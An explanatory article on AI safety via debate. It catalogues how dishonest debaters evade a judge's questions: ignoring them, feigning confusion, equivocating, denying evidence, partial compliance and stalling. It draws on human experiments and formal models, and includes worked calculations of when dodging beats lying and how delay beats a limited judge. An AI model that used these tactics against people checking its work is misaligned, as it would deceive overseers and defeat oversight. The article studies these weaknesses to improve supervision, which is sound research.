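# Evasion, stalling and non-answers by debaters under questioning

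## Questions in AI debates and what counts as not answering

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described it as a training game in which two AI agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, a system trained to win should end up telling the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie.

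When asked about a weak spot in their case, debaters can change the subject, stay vague or claim not to understand instead of lying. Such a reply may contain nothing to refute, so how well debate works depends partly on how judges assess it.

### Why the judge has to rely on the debaters

Developers commonly have people score or rank a language model's outputs, then train the model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell a true answer from a false one will reward answers that merely sound true. Debate gives such raters a second expert with a reason to point out what the first one got wrong or left out.

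Experiments on debate have to recreate the gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) required the debaters to know more than the judge, because otherwise the judge could do as well by answering directly. They also wanted the judge to be able to check at least some facts, since people can't usefully debate the result of a coin flip that the judge never sees.

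In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments assign the answers. Michael and colleagues did so to guarantee that one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one, which lets researchers measure whether judges can tell the difference. The labels "honest" and "dishonest" refer only to whether a debater was assigned the correct or incorrect answer. Michael and colleagues report at least one honest debater who lied on purpose, thinking it would help, and a dishonest debater can in principle complete a debate without saying anything false.

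Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. With no opponent, the judge alone has to notice what the consultant has left out and ask about it.

### Who gets to ask

In the original game the judge only reads and decides, and several experiments have kept this rule. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran their standard debates for three rounds and showed the judge the finished transcript. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, with no questions from the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*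 (2026) has six set speeches about a detective story, three for each side. In these formats debaters can still question each other in their speeches, but the judge cannot ask anything.

Other protocols let the judge ask questions. Khan and colleagues also tested an interactive version in which the judge could ask either side a question after each round, visible to everyone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a similar setup, with AI debaters arguing over claims about COVID-19. In consultancy, the judge normally asks questions even if the debate format doesn't allow them, so a study can include many questions to consultants but none to debaters.

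Researchers began letting judges ask questions because debaters who heard nothing from the judge could not tell what the judge understood or thought. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts on a point of theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In their next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. Michael and colleagues had a similar problem in their pilots. Without a judge's comments, debaters could not tell whether they had dealt with a point, and opponents could bait them into arguing it again. Some debates ended too early because the honest debater thought they had already won.

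### The New York University experiment

Michael and colleagues at New York University ran the main experiment in which people have debated under a judge's questions. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The team collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. The language model GPT-4 took the expert's role in some of these, but the judges were always human.

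The questions came from a reading-comprehension dataset built on old science-fiction stories, averaging about 27,700 characters in length. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. General knowledge barely helped because the stories are invented, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

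The judge began each debate by stating a credence, meaning the probability the judge gave to each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotes, excerpts the interface marked as copied word for word from the story. The rest of a speech was uncertified. On each turn, the judge could write up to 750 characters of questions, complaints or demands for evidence, and gave an updated credence, so the debaters could see how their last replies had affected it. The judge decided when to end the debate, under a scoring rule that rewarded accurate credences and deducted a little for each extra round. In consultancy, the single expert had 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 of quotes.

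The researchers also guarded against tells, the signs of lying that human debaters give off but an AI system might not. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates between humans and 74% of the human consultancies. The rules said little about answering. GPT-4's instructions explicitly allow a debater to ignore an objection and the opponent to keep raising it. After each session, participants rated each debater from one to five on how well they had responded to the judge's concerns and on clash, the degree to which a debater responds to the opponent's arguments. Those ratings cover a whole debate, so they cannot show how often a debater left a particular question unanswered.

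In one published transcript, the debaters argue about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge leaned towards the wrong answer and asked the debater defending it to quote a certain passage in full. The debater quoted a different part of the same scene. When the judge asked again, the debater agreed at once, explained that the passage was too long for the quote limit, and quoted parts of it. The debater may have been hiding something the first time, or may have been in a hurry or thought the other lines were better evidence.

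### Five replies to a damaging question

That uncertainty about motive is the main difficulty. Suppose the debaters disagree about why a freighter in the hidden story turns back mid-voyage. The honest debater argues that the captain wanted to rescue a stranded crew, and the dishonest debater argues that the ship was short of fuel. The judge asks the dishonest debater whether the captain knew about the fuel before giving the order. In the story the captain finds out only afterwards, but the scenes are out of order and a reader could easily miss this.

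| Reply | State of the debater's knowledge | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Knows the captain found out later | "No, the captain found out afterwards." |
| Lie | Knows the captain found out later | "Yes, the engineer had reported it that morning." |
| Evasion | Knows the captain found out later | "The scenes jump around in time, so it's hard to pin down. The tanks were nearly empty, though." |
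| Hedged answer | Thinks it was later but is not sure | "The scenes jump around in time, so it's hard to pin down. Possibly not until later." |
| Sincere "I don't know" | Has lost track of the order of events | "The scenes jump around in time, so it's hard to pin down. I couldn't work it out." |

A non-answer is a reply that, for any reason, does not give the requested information, so evasions and a sincere "I don't know" both count. An evasion is a non-answer that the debater chose because a straight answer would hurt their case. Only the debater's reason for giving it distinguishes it from a sincere "I don't know". Hedging means answering with stated uncertainty or qualifications, whether or not they are warranted. For example, "Possibly not until later" is a hedge that gives the judge a little information.

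Evasion and lying can overlap. A debater who knows the answer but says "I don't know" is evading the question and also lying about what they know, though the opponent will have a hard time proving the lie. Claiming that the story contains no evidence for the other answer, when it does, is a plain lie about the text. This came up in the New York University group's feedback sessions as a tactic for dishonest consultants, along with the advice that acting compliant can also help. In a debate, an opponent could expose the lie by quoting the evidence.

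Both honest and dishonest debaters sometimes plead confusion. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest debater began by admitting that the story was confusing. In a consultancy on the same story and question, the consultant defending the wrong answer also called it confusing several times. Both may well have meant it. Hedging can also be warranted. When Michael and colleagues asked debaters afterwards whether the official answer was correct, the debaters rated it as wholly arguable 10% of the time. A judge who has not read the story cannot easily tell sincere confusion or warranted hedging from calculated evasion.

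### The dishonest debater's choice

A dishonest debater who is asked a damaging question can tell the truth, lie, or avoid answering. Telling the truth loses the point. A lie may win it, but the opponent has read the same story and can respond with a certified quote. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to vote automatically against a liar, since honest debaters also make mistakes, but they found that judges usually judged a debater harshly when caught in an obvious lie. A non-answer makes no false claim about the story that anyone could expose, but it risks arousing suspicion.

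Even a false answer gives the opponent something to test if it contains some detail. Irving and Askell reproduce a debate in which the dishonest debater claimed that a certain quantum algorithm quickly solves a hard logic problem. The honest debater asked for one step of the algorithm as an explicit matrix. The dishonest debater supplied a definition, which the honest debater used to show that the probabilities no longer added up to one. A vaguer reply would have been safer for the dishonest debater, at least for that round.

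The trade-off can be put in numbers. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, which makes a collapse towards zero very expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge is at 50% when the question comes and that the reply settles the final credence. The truth would take the dishonest debater's answer down to 20%, a score of −2.32. A non-answer arouses some suspicion and leaves it at 40%, a score of −1.32. A lie lifts it to 60% (−0.74) if it holds, and sinks it to 5% (−4.32) if the opponent exposes it. Writing *q* for the chance of exposure, lying beats dodging only if

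−0.74(1 − *q*) − 4.32*q* > −1.32,

which means that *q* has to be below about 0.16. On these figures, an opponent who catches one lie in five is enough to make dodging the better move. In consultancy, where only the judge can catch a lie, *q* is likely to be smaller and lying looks more attractive. Good opponents may therefore push dishonest debaters out of lying and into evasion.

This result depends heavily on the 40% figure. A judge who took the non-answer as an admission might drop to 20%, and then dodging would work no better than telling the truth. The opponent can also counter the dodge by answering the question with a quote that shows when the captain found out. Evasion helps most when the opponent has missed the relevant passage or doesn't pursue the question, and in consultancy, where there is no opponent to supply the passage.

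Much therefore depends on whether judges notice a non-answer and change their credence by about as much as it warrants. Another open question is how much this inference harms honest debaters, who also misread stories, reach the character limit and have real doubts. A judge who treated every non-answer as a confession would take away the dishonest debater's safest option, but would also give an honest debater who had lost track of the freighter's fuel a reason to bluff.

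## The ways debaters avoid a question

A debater who wants neither to tell the truth nor to lie still has to write some reply. That reply affects how easily the judge can see that the question is unanswered, and how much work the opponent must do to ask it again.

### OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics problems before judges who understood much less physics (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time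 after reading for at most ten minutes.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to collect many verdicts from paid online workers, but the workers rushed. It then tried smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

For debate to work, the honest debater must be able to pick out the flawed part of the opposing argument and keep attention on it until the judge can see the flaw. In these free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often prevent this by ignoring a question, pretending to misunderstand it, or complaining that it was too loosely worded to answer. Judges struggled to track which questions and objections the debaters had dealt with. The two sides often repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling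 points instead of narrowing down their disagreement.

A debater who faces a criticism can also reply that the real problem is in the opponent's argument. Beth Barnes, who led the write-up, described this move in a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety research. Filan asked whether a judge with better reading comprehension would recognize the evasion. Barnes thought better reading wouldn't be enough, because when two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into.

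Barnes and colleagues did not publish counts of these moves. They had given up statistical comparisons so they could find failures and change the rules quickly, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. Their account is good evidence that a capable person defending a wrong answer can find ways to evade questions, but weak evidence of how often debaters would do so in ordinary play.

The New York University transcripts give a better view of individual exchanges. Michael and colleagues published five randomly selected debates between people, along with several they chose because they found them interesting.

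### Ignoring the question, or answering a different one

Psychologists who study political interviews have names for some of the same moves. In 1993 Peter Bull and K. Mayer published a study of how Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock avoided replying in eight television interviews from the 1987 British election. Bull revisits the study in *Equivocation*. He put the number of ways of not replying at 35 or more in *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003), and listed 43 in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (2025).

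A non-answer corresponds to what Bull calls a non-reply, so even a relevant or friendly response can be one. According to the 2003 article, non-replies are so common because people tend to equivocate when every straight answer would have bad consequences but the other person still expects a reply. A dishonest debater facing a damaging question is in much the same position.

The most direct way to avoid a question is to ignore it. One of the randomly drawn debates was about the story "The Princess and the Physicist". The debaters argued over whether a people called the Uxen lived on just one planet, which was the correct answer, or survived only as a royal family. After the opening statements, the judge was 75% confident in the correct answer and asked the dishonest debater for any evidence about the royal family. The dishonest debater replied only with a joke, asking the judge to vote for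 them because it would make them happy. The judge ended the debate 99% confident in the correct answer.

A joke in place of an answer is easy to spot, and this debater had probably given up. In the same round, the honest debater also left a question unanswered, but less obviously, and the judge didn't mention it. The judge had asked for proof that some maids in an earlier quote were Uxen. The honest debater, who had just taken over the debate from someone else, quoted another line about an auction of maids, but it didn't identify which people the maids came from.

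Ignoring a question works better if the debater says something relevant instead. In *Can't answer?*, Bull and Strawson studied Theresa May's first 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly questioning of the British prime minister in Parliament. May replied to 11% of the questions from Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition. They describe her style as covert because it relied largely on ignoring questions or modifying them, which means answering a similar question instead.

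Debaters can avoid a question with genuine evidence. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", another story from the random sample, two spacemen looking for an asteroid find a woman, Starre, living on it. The debaters disagreed about what gave her the right to claim it. The correct answer was a common-law rule that gives asteroids up to a certain size to whoever is on them, and the wrong answer was that her grandfather had bought it for her.

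The judge asked the dishonest debater for evidence of the purchase. The debater replied with five certified quotes, which established that Starre was the rich man's granddaughter, that other rich men had held weddings on asteroids, that the spacemen's firm advertised asteroids for people's backyards, and that Starre had made a wedding on an asteroid a condition of marrying. None of the quotes mentioned the grandfather buying anything. Instead, they supported the easier claim that he was the sort of man who might buy an asteroid.

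A reply like this looks cooperative because every quote in it is real. A judge can detect the evasion by checking whether the quotes themselves contain the requested fact and ignoring the sentences around them. This judge did so and ended the debate with 99% on the correct answer, because the debater had still produced no evidence of a purchase. It was an easy case, though, since the judge had already reached 91% before reading the five quotes.

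### Claiming not to understand, and asking a question back

Barnes and colleagues reproduce a short exchange from a physics debate about icebergs with different things inside them. After securing agreement on one point, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the iceberg melted if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place.

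It would. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. If the iceberg has mass *m* and water has density *ρ*, then

volume of water displaced by the iceberg = *m*/*ρ* = volume of the iceberg once it has melted.

The meltwater exactly fills the space that the iceberg took up below the surface, however the density varies within the ice. The honest debater was probably leading up to the air bubble, which can be treated as an extreme case of uneven density. An opponent who said yes would find it hard to argue later that a bubble makes the level rise or fall.

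The dishonest debater asked what the honest debater meant by the density varying, and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. They then asked why the honest debater had given the same answer for icebergs A and W when their densities differed. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was feigning confusion to gain time, and used the last question to try to take control of the debate.

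A judge would have had trouble seeing this. Overall density and local density are different, and a careful physicist might well ask which one the question was about. But the answer is the same either way as long as the iceberg floats, so a debater who understood the physics and wanted to be helpful could have said so and answered at once. A request for clarification looks suspicious when no clarification would change the answer, but a judge needs some physics to recognise that. A judge without the physics has to wait and see whether the debater answers once the opponent has clarified the question.

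The counter-question made things harder for the honest debater. Until then, only the dishonest debater had a question to answer. Now the honest debater had to explain what they meant, deal with the new question and remember to repeat the old one, all within a few hundred characters. Concentrating on the new question might let the old one go unanswered, but refusing to answer the new one would make them look evasive.

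The new question also implied that different densities should produce different water levels, a natural mistake for a layperson. Debaters often have good reasons to question each other, so a counter-question alone is weak evidence of evasion. This one is a warning sign because the debater asked it without first answering the original question.

### Staying vague

A vague reply stays on the subject but leaves out the detail that would settle the point. After analysing interviews with May, Bull added a category for non-specific responses to specific questions, which Bott describes in a series of blog posts about equivocation. In the debate about the Uxen, the judge complained after the opening statements that the dishonest debater had offered only general context.

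General remarks of this kind are fairly easy to challenge. A word with two meanings is harder to challenge, because the debater can sound precise every time they use it. Barnes and colleagues saw this problem most often after they replaced free-text debate with a stricter format, in which each round focused on one disputed claim and a debater's argument could be no longer than 250 characters.

In one debate, again about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" can mean two things:

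- **The ice alone.** More ice now lies below the waterline, so this displacement does increase. But the ice is only filling space that the trapped air used to take up, so no water has to spill.
- **The ice together with the air.** An increase in this displacement would make the water rise. But it doesn't increase, because the weight of the floating object has hardly changed.

The argument needs the first meaning to show that displacement increases and the second to show that water spills. The debater can talk about the ice when asked why displacement increases and about the whole iceberg when asked why the water spills. Either reply may pass as a direct answer, but the debater evades the question by never settling on one meaning for the whole argument. Barnes and colleagues compare this with the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, pretends to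 have meant a more modest one.

The honest debater has to put the two uses side by side and explain why they conflict to expose the switch. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably with so little space and a judge who had only just learned the concept. They expected the problem to get worse with less familiar concepts. They also saw no simple rule that would help. A judge who ruled against every ambiguous claim would punish both sides, because honest debaters inevitably write ambiguous sentences too.

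### Denying that the evidence exists

Debaters can also say that the story contains nothing relevant to the question. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the dishonest debater's opening statement said that nothing in the story indicated the asteroid's size or suggested that size mattered. The honest debater's opening, written at the same time, quoted the rule about asteroids up to a certain size. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 50% to 85%, and the judge asked the dishonest debater to respond to the quote. The dishonest debater then argued instead that Starre had a reason to lie about the rule.

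The same denial is safer in consultancy, where no opponent can supply the quote, and dishonest consultants were advised to use it in the New York University feedback sessions. But Michael and colleagues note that judges may wonder why a question would include an answer that nothing in the story supports. The advice to act compliant was meant especially for dealing with a judge who had become suspicious for this reason.

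A compliant consultant might offer weak evidence for the other answer and then explain it away. One consultant arguing about Pashkov did something close to this, presenting the Cubans' arrest as the only evidence they could think of for the other side. The same sessions led to a warning that judges shouldn't believe a debater just because the debater engages with them.

These notes record what experienced players thought was worth trying. Michael and colleagues did not count how often consultants used either tactic or compare how well the two worked.

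A debater can also blame the source for a lack of evidence, which is a softer form of denial. In a debate about the story "Jupiter's Joke", the dishonest debater argued that the title referred to scorpion-like creatures tricking a man called Casey Ritter, whose emeralds they planned to steal before holding him for ransom. When the judge asked for evidence of the plan, the debater replied that there was no direct evidence because the story broke off too early. The debater then quoted lines to show that the creatures' queen was ferocious, liked jewels and disliked humans, and pointed out that the honest debater had put the emeralds on the wrong planet.

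The judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 65% to 50%, but the judge still wanted to know exactly how the creatures were tricking Ritter. The dishonest debater offered what they called the best explanation of an "implied" trick. The missing ransom plan never became the deciding issue. The judge finished at 90% for the wrong answer, mainly because they believed they had caught the honest debater lying twice.

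The excuse may have been true. In the latest part of the story that the debaters quoted, the queen is screaming and thrashing about, and nothing has been resolved. But the excuse also weakened the answer it was meant to protect. If the story stopped before anyone planned a ransom, it is hard to see why the question's writer would have thought the title referred to one. The judge could have reasoned this way without reading the story.

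### Complying in part

The debate over why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans in the story "The Cool War" combines several of these moves. Michael and colleagues picked it because the judge answered correctly in the debate but incorrectly in a consultancy on the same question, so it isn't a typical case.

The honest debater claimed that Pashkov wanted scapegoats. To counter this, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov saying during the sale that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States, then quoted a later exchange about ammunition. The judge wanted to read everything between the two quotes.

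| Point in the debate | Judge's credence in the correct answer | Judge's request to the dishonest debater | Dishonest debater's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the opening statements | 50% | None | Quotes two parts of the arms sale |
| After the opening statements | 30% | Say whether the honest debater's account is right, and quote the whole passage | Calls the honest debater's evidence confusing and quotes a later part of the scene |
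| After the second speeches | 60% | Quote the whole passage and explain its context | Agrees, mentions the quote limit and quotes part of the passage without explaining its context |
| After the third speeches | 99% | None, as the judge ends the debate | None |

The missing lines mattered because they contained the first step in framing the Cubans. As Pashkov sits down with them, his elbow rests on an invoice, and moments later the invoice is in his pocket. He later leaves it in a stolen car. The Cubans are arrested after a report mentions the car and an invoice for six cases of ammunition.

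The honest debater explained that Pashkov used an ambulance to switch places with an American colonel who was in hospital. In the second speech, the dishonest debater didn't say whether the honest debater's account was right. They claimed to be unsure how the ambulance was relevant, then said they would go on the offensive because the other side's argument had little content.

The debater also quoted a part of the scene in which Pashkov accepts cigars and jokes about sending dictators to Siberia. That quote took up the full allowance for a turn, about 250 characters. The limit can explain why the debater did not quote the whole passage the judge wanted, but not why they used the allowance on something else instead of quoting some of the missing part.

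The judge asked again, saying the passage was the only part of the dishonest debater's evidence that mattered. The debater replied that it was 429 words long, apparently meaning characters, and that the limit was 250. This time the excuse was valid, because the whole passage could not fit in a single turn. The debater quoted part of it, including the line that helped the honest debater most, in which the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket.

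That makes deliberate concealment less certain. A debater who knew why the invoice mattered had good reason to leave that line out and blame the limit. This debater may have missed its significance, or decided that withholding it any longer would look worse than showing it.

The judge's credences don't settle the matter either. They rose from 30% to 60% after the dishonest debater failed to produce the passage, but the judge also admitted at that point to overlooking the honest debater's mention of arms. At the end, the judge explained the jump to 99% by saying that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater hadn't contested any of it. The judge did not mention the delay over the passage.

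Partial compliance is hard to penalise because the debater has done some of what the judge asked. A judge who asks two questions at once may get an answer to one and forget the other. Here the judge noticed the missing passage and asked for it again, but did not repeat the question about whether the honest debater's account was right. Checking the reply against each part of the request would have caught both omissions.

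### Repeating a stock line

A debater with no answer can repeat their strongest earlier point. Barnes and colleagues saw this when their free-text debates stopped making progress. In a debate about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the dishonest debater said in all three speeches that Starre's grandfather had bought the asteroid. In the second speech they called this abundantly clear, and the judge objected that they had only asserted it.

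Repetition can make an open question look settled. It resembles another habit Bull and Strawson found in May's replies, stating or implying that she had already answered. The dishonest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" gave the same impression by introducing the claim with "again", though they had never supported it. A judge can test such a reply by ignoring what the debater said earlier and checking whether the reply itself contains anything that bears on the question.

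Repeated quotes were easier to notice than repeated claims because the New York University interface listed the quotes beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story. Michael and colleagues found that only 3% of the quoted material in debates between people was redundant. GPT-4 repeated itself much more. When it debated the same question, it returned in speech after speech to Pashkov's remark about disturbances.

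Debaters with a good case may also repeat themselves, because they have little to add. The honest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" quoted the rule about small asteroids, which stated the fact in dispute, and then mostly kept telling the judge that the evidence was explicit and that it was time to vote.

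## Stalling when rounds and patience are limited

Every judge has to stop at some point. If a question is still open by then, the judge falls back on the impression left by the earlier speeches. A debater whose case looks good at first but worse under examination therefore gains by using up the examination time, even if the judge notices the delay.

A judge who never ended the debate would avoid this, but the method would lose its purpose. Michael and colleagues point out that with unlimited rounds the debaters could reveal the whole story, and the judge would know as much as they do. Their debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story.

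### A model in which delay wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which stalling can be the best strategy. They describe a world as a list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, …, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters are asked for the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters can see the whole world, and each picks an answer. They then take turns revealing the value of one new feature, starting with a randomly chosen debater.

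The judge starts knowing how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature revealed, but has the patience for only 2*N* arguments, *N* from each side. The judge's final estimate is the average value of *f* across the worlds that fit the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

If the question depends on *N* features or fewer, the honest debater wins by revealing all of them without help. With even one more relevant feature, the debate can fail completely. Suppose the answer is 1 if six particular features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all six are 1, and each debater has three turns. The honest debater reveals three of the six, which raises the judge's estimate from 1/64 to 1/8. The dishonest debater, arguing for 0, wins by spending all three turns on unrelated features, which is the closest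 the model comes to a non-answer.

Stalling takes a more active form when the dishonest debater has a misleading fact to reveal. Kovařík and Carey represent this with a stalling function of two features, *x* and *y*:

*S*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *x* = 1 and *y* ≠ 1, and *S*(*x*, *y*) = 1 otherwise.

Here *x* = 1 stands for an unlikely problem and *y* = 1 for an equally unlikely fix. In the freighter story, the problem might be that the tanks were nearly empty, and the fix might be that the captain learned this only after turning back.

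In a small example, the question is what *w*₁ × *S*(*x*, *y*) equals. All three features are in fact 1, so the true answer is 1. Before the debate, each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the chance that *x* is exactly 1 is zero and the judge can ignore the problem.

| Turn | Feature revealed | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | None | 0.5 |
| Honest debater | *w*₁ = 1 | 1 |
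| Dishonest debater | *x* = 1 | 0 |
| Honest debater | *y* = 1 | 1 |

Once the judge learns the misleading fact that *x* = 1, the true answer can be right only if *y* = 1, which seems extremely unlikely until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal it. A judge who stops after two arguments therefore has an estimate of 0. The honest debater could make *x* = 1 harmless by revealing *y* = 1 first, but would then have no turn left for *w*₁, and the estimate would stay at 0.5.

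The honest debater can need many more turns than this. Kovařík and Carey also consider a version in which the fix works only if *k* features all equal 1, so dealing with one argument takes *k* turns. A question can also contain several such problems. If two features settle the original question and the dishonest debater can raise three problems that each need four fixes, the honest debater has to make 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 arguments against the opponent's three. With ten turns each, the honest debater loses, even though every statement in the debate is true and the judge updates correctly.

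This kind of delay works because one argument can cancel another. In a variant where every feature is an independent piece of evidence, the arguments add up, and the judge can sometimes tell early who will win. Suppose a debater with two turns left faces odds of 9 to 1 against, after making an argument that improved the odds by a factor of 1.5. If debaters always present their strongest evidence first, the last two arguments can improve the odds by at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, to 4 to 1 against, so the judge can safely stop. When a debater holds back an argument like *x* = 1, the evidence is no longer independent and the strongest argument no longer comes first.

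### What the model leaves out

In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters never lie, because the judge can check one feature per debate and an opponent could point out any lie and have it punished. Nobody asks questions, although the model could be extended to include a judge who does. Debaters therefore stall by revealing distracting or irrelevant truths, never by ignoring a direct request. The judge is also naive and treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them for effect. A real judge might wonder why a debater keeps talking about unrelated features.

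The debaters also can't make general claims. Kovařík and Carey expect that allowing these would save a lot of time. An honest debater could claim that all four fixes hold and challenge the opponent to name one that doesn't. The judge would then only have to check the one the opponent named. But the opponent might dodge the challenge, so the saving depends on the judge treating a refusal to name one as accepting the claim.

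*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other either accepts it or points to a single step as wrong. Staying silent counts as accepting. The judge checks only the disputed step, and for a computation with *m* steps has to read at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps. A longer argument therefore adds very little to the judge's reading.

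However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters, who can always find the wrong step. Real debaters may face an argument that is quick to produce but too long for them to find its flaw. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a debater loses for relying on an argument that a few small errors could overturn. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

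Suppose a debater says that two thirds of the papers are supportive. If the overall claim is false, at most half are, so the debater has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks a paper at random from that two thirds has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one. Eight such picks would find at least one about 90% of the time. But if the debater says that just 50 of 99 papers are supportive, a single misreported paper could change the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile and win without checking any.

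The rule removes one way to waste an opponent's time, but it also restricts honest debaters. A long proof that depends on every step is fragile in the same sense, so an honest debater would have to find a less fragile argument or lose.

### When another question is worth asking

In the New York University experiment, the judge decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues scored judges by

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

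where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Certainty in the correct answer scores 0 before the deduction, and a credence of 50% scores −1.

A calibrated judge is one who turns out to be right 90% of the time when 90% confident, and similarly at other levels. If such a judge has credence *c* in the favoured answer, the expected score before the deduction is

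*E*(*c*) = *c* log₂(*c*) + (1 − *c*) log₂(1 − *c*).

This comes to −0.469 at 90% and −0.402 at 92%, so the increase in confidence gains about 0.067 bits, more than the 0.05 penalty for another round. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with this calculation in mind, hoping that judges would continue until they were very confident or fairly sure that another round wouldn't help.

A judge can't count on becoming more confident, though. A calibrated judge who expected the next reply to lead to 92% would already be at 92%. The reply may raise or lower the credence, but the possible results must average 90%. The judge should check whether the average of *E* over those results exceeds the current value by more than 0.05.

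Suppose a judge who is 90% confident is considering asking when the freighter's captain found out about the fuel. If the reply would raise that confidence to 92% four times out of five and lower it to 82% otherwise, the expected gain is only 0.011 bits, and the judge should stop. If it would raise it to 95% four times out of five and lower it to 70% otherwise, the expected gain is 0.064 bits, and the question is just worth asking. Above about 99.4% confidence, even a question certain to settle the matter would not be worth the penalty.

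Evasion lowers the value of asking. If the debater dodges a fraction *e* of such questions and the judge learns nothing from a dodge, the expected gain from the better question falls to 0.064(1 − *e*). This is less than the 0.05 needed to justify asking once the debater dodges more than about one question in five, so a reputation for dodging could lead a sensible judge to stop asking. But if dishonest debaters dodge more often than honest ones, a dodge is itself evidence, and the question may still be worth asking.

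The scoring rule also gave debaters no direct reason to hurry. Michael and colleagues penalized only the judge for extra rounds, because they did not want debaters who expected to lose to make worse arguments just to finish sooner. Delay can help even a debater who is losing badly. Under their scoring, a debater gets −3.32 if the judge's final probability for their answer is 10%, and −6.64 if it is 1%, so a debater at 10% who stalls until the judge gives up can avoid a much lower score.

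A round of debate between people moved the judge 0.09 bits towards the correct answer on average, well above the penalty for a round, while a round of human consultancy moved the judge only 0.01 bits. Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging four rounds, and one judge questioning a consultant about the story "Muck Man" needed nine speeches to reach the correct answer. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges of consultancies would have done better on average by stopping immediately at 50% credence. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from stalling, since a consultant can also mislead a judge with prompt, detailed replies.

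Extra turns may matter more when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model with a deliberately weakened AI judge. Accuracy was lowest when the judge saw only the first debater's argument, higher when a second debater could criticise it, and highest when the first debater could then reply. Training with the weakened judge and the reply led to almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The comparison covers extra speeches in general, so it provides little evidence about whether a weak judge should keep pressing a debater who won't answer.

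### Judges who stopped too soon

Michael and colleagues labelled the likely causes of judges' mistakes in debates between people. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had switched to the other answer and stopped immediately, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. For human consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%.

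Judges got only about 24 of the 154 debates wrong, so the percentages represent roughly six debates and two debates. Michael and colleagues also did not report how often judges stopped after one round and were right, so we can't tell how much riskier early stopping was. But some judges did stop before either debater could challenge the other's opening statement.

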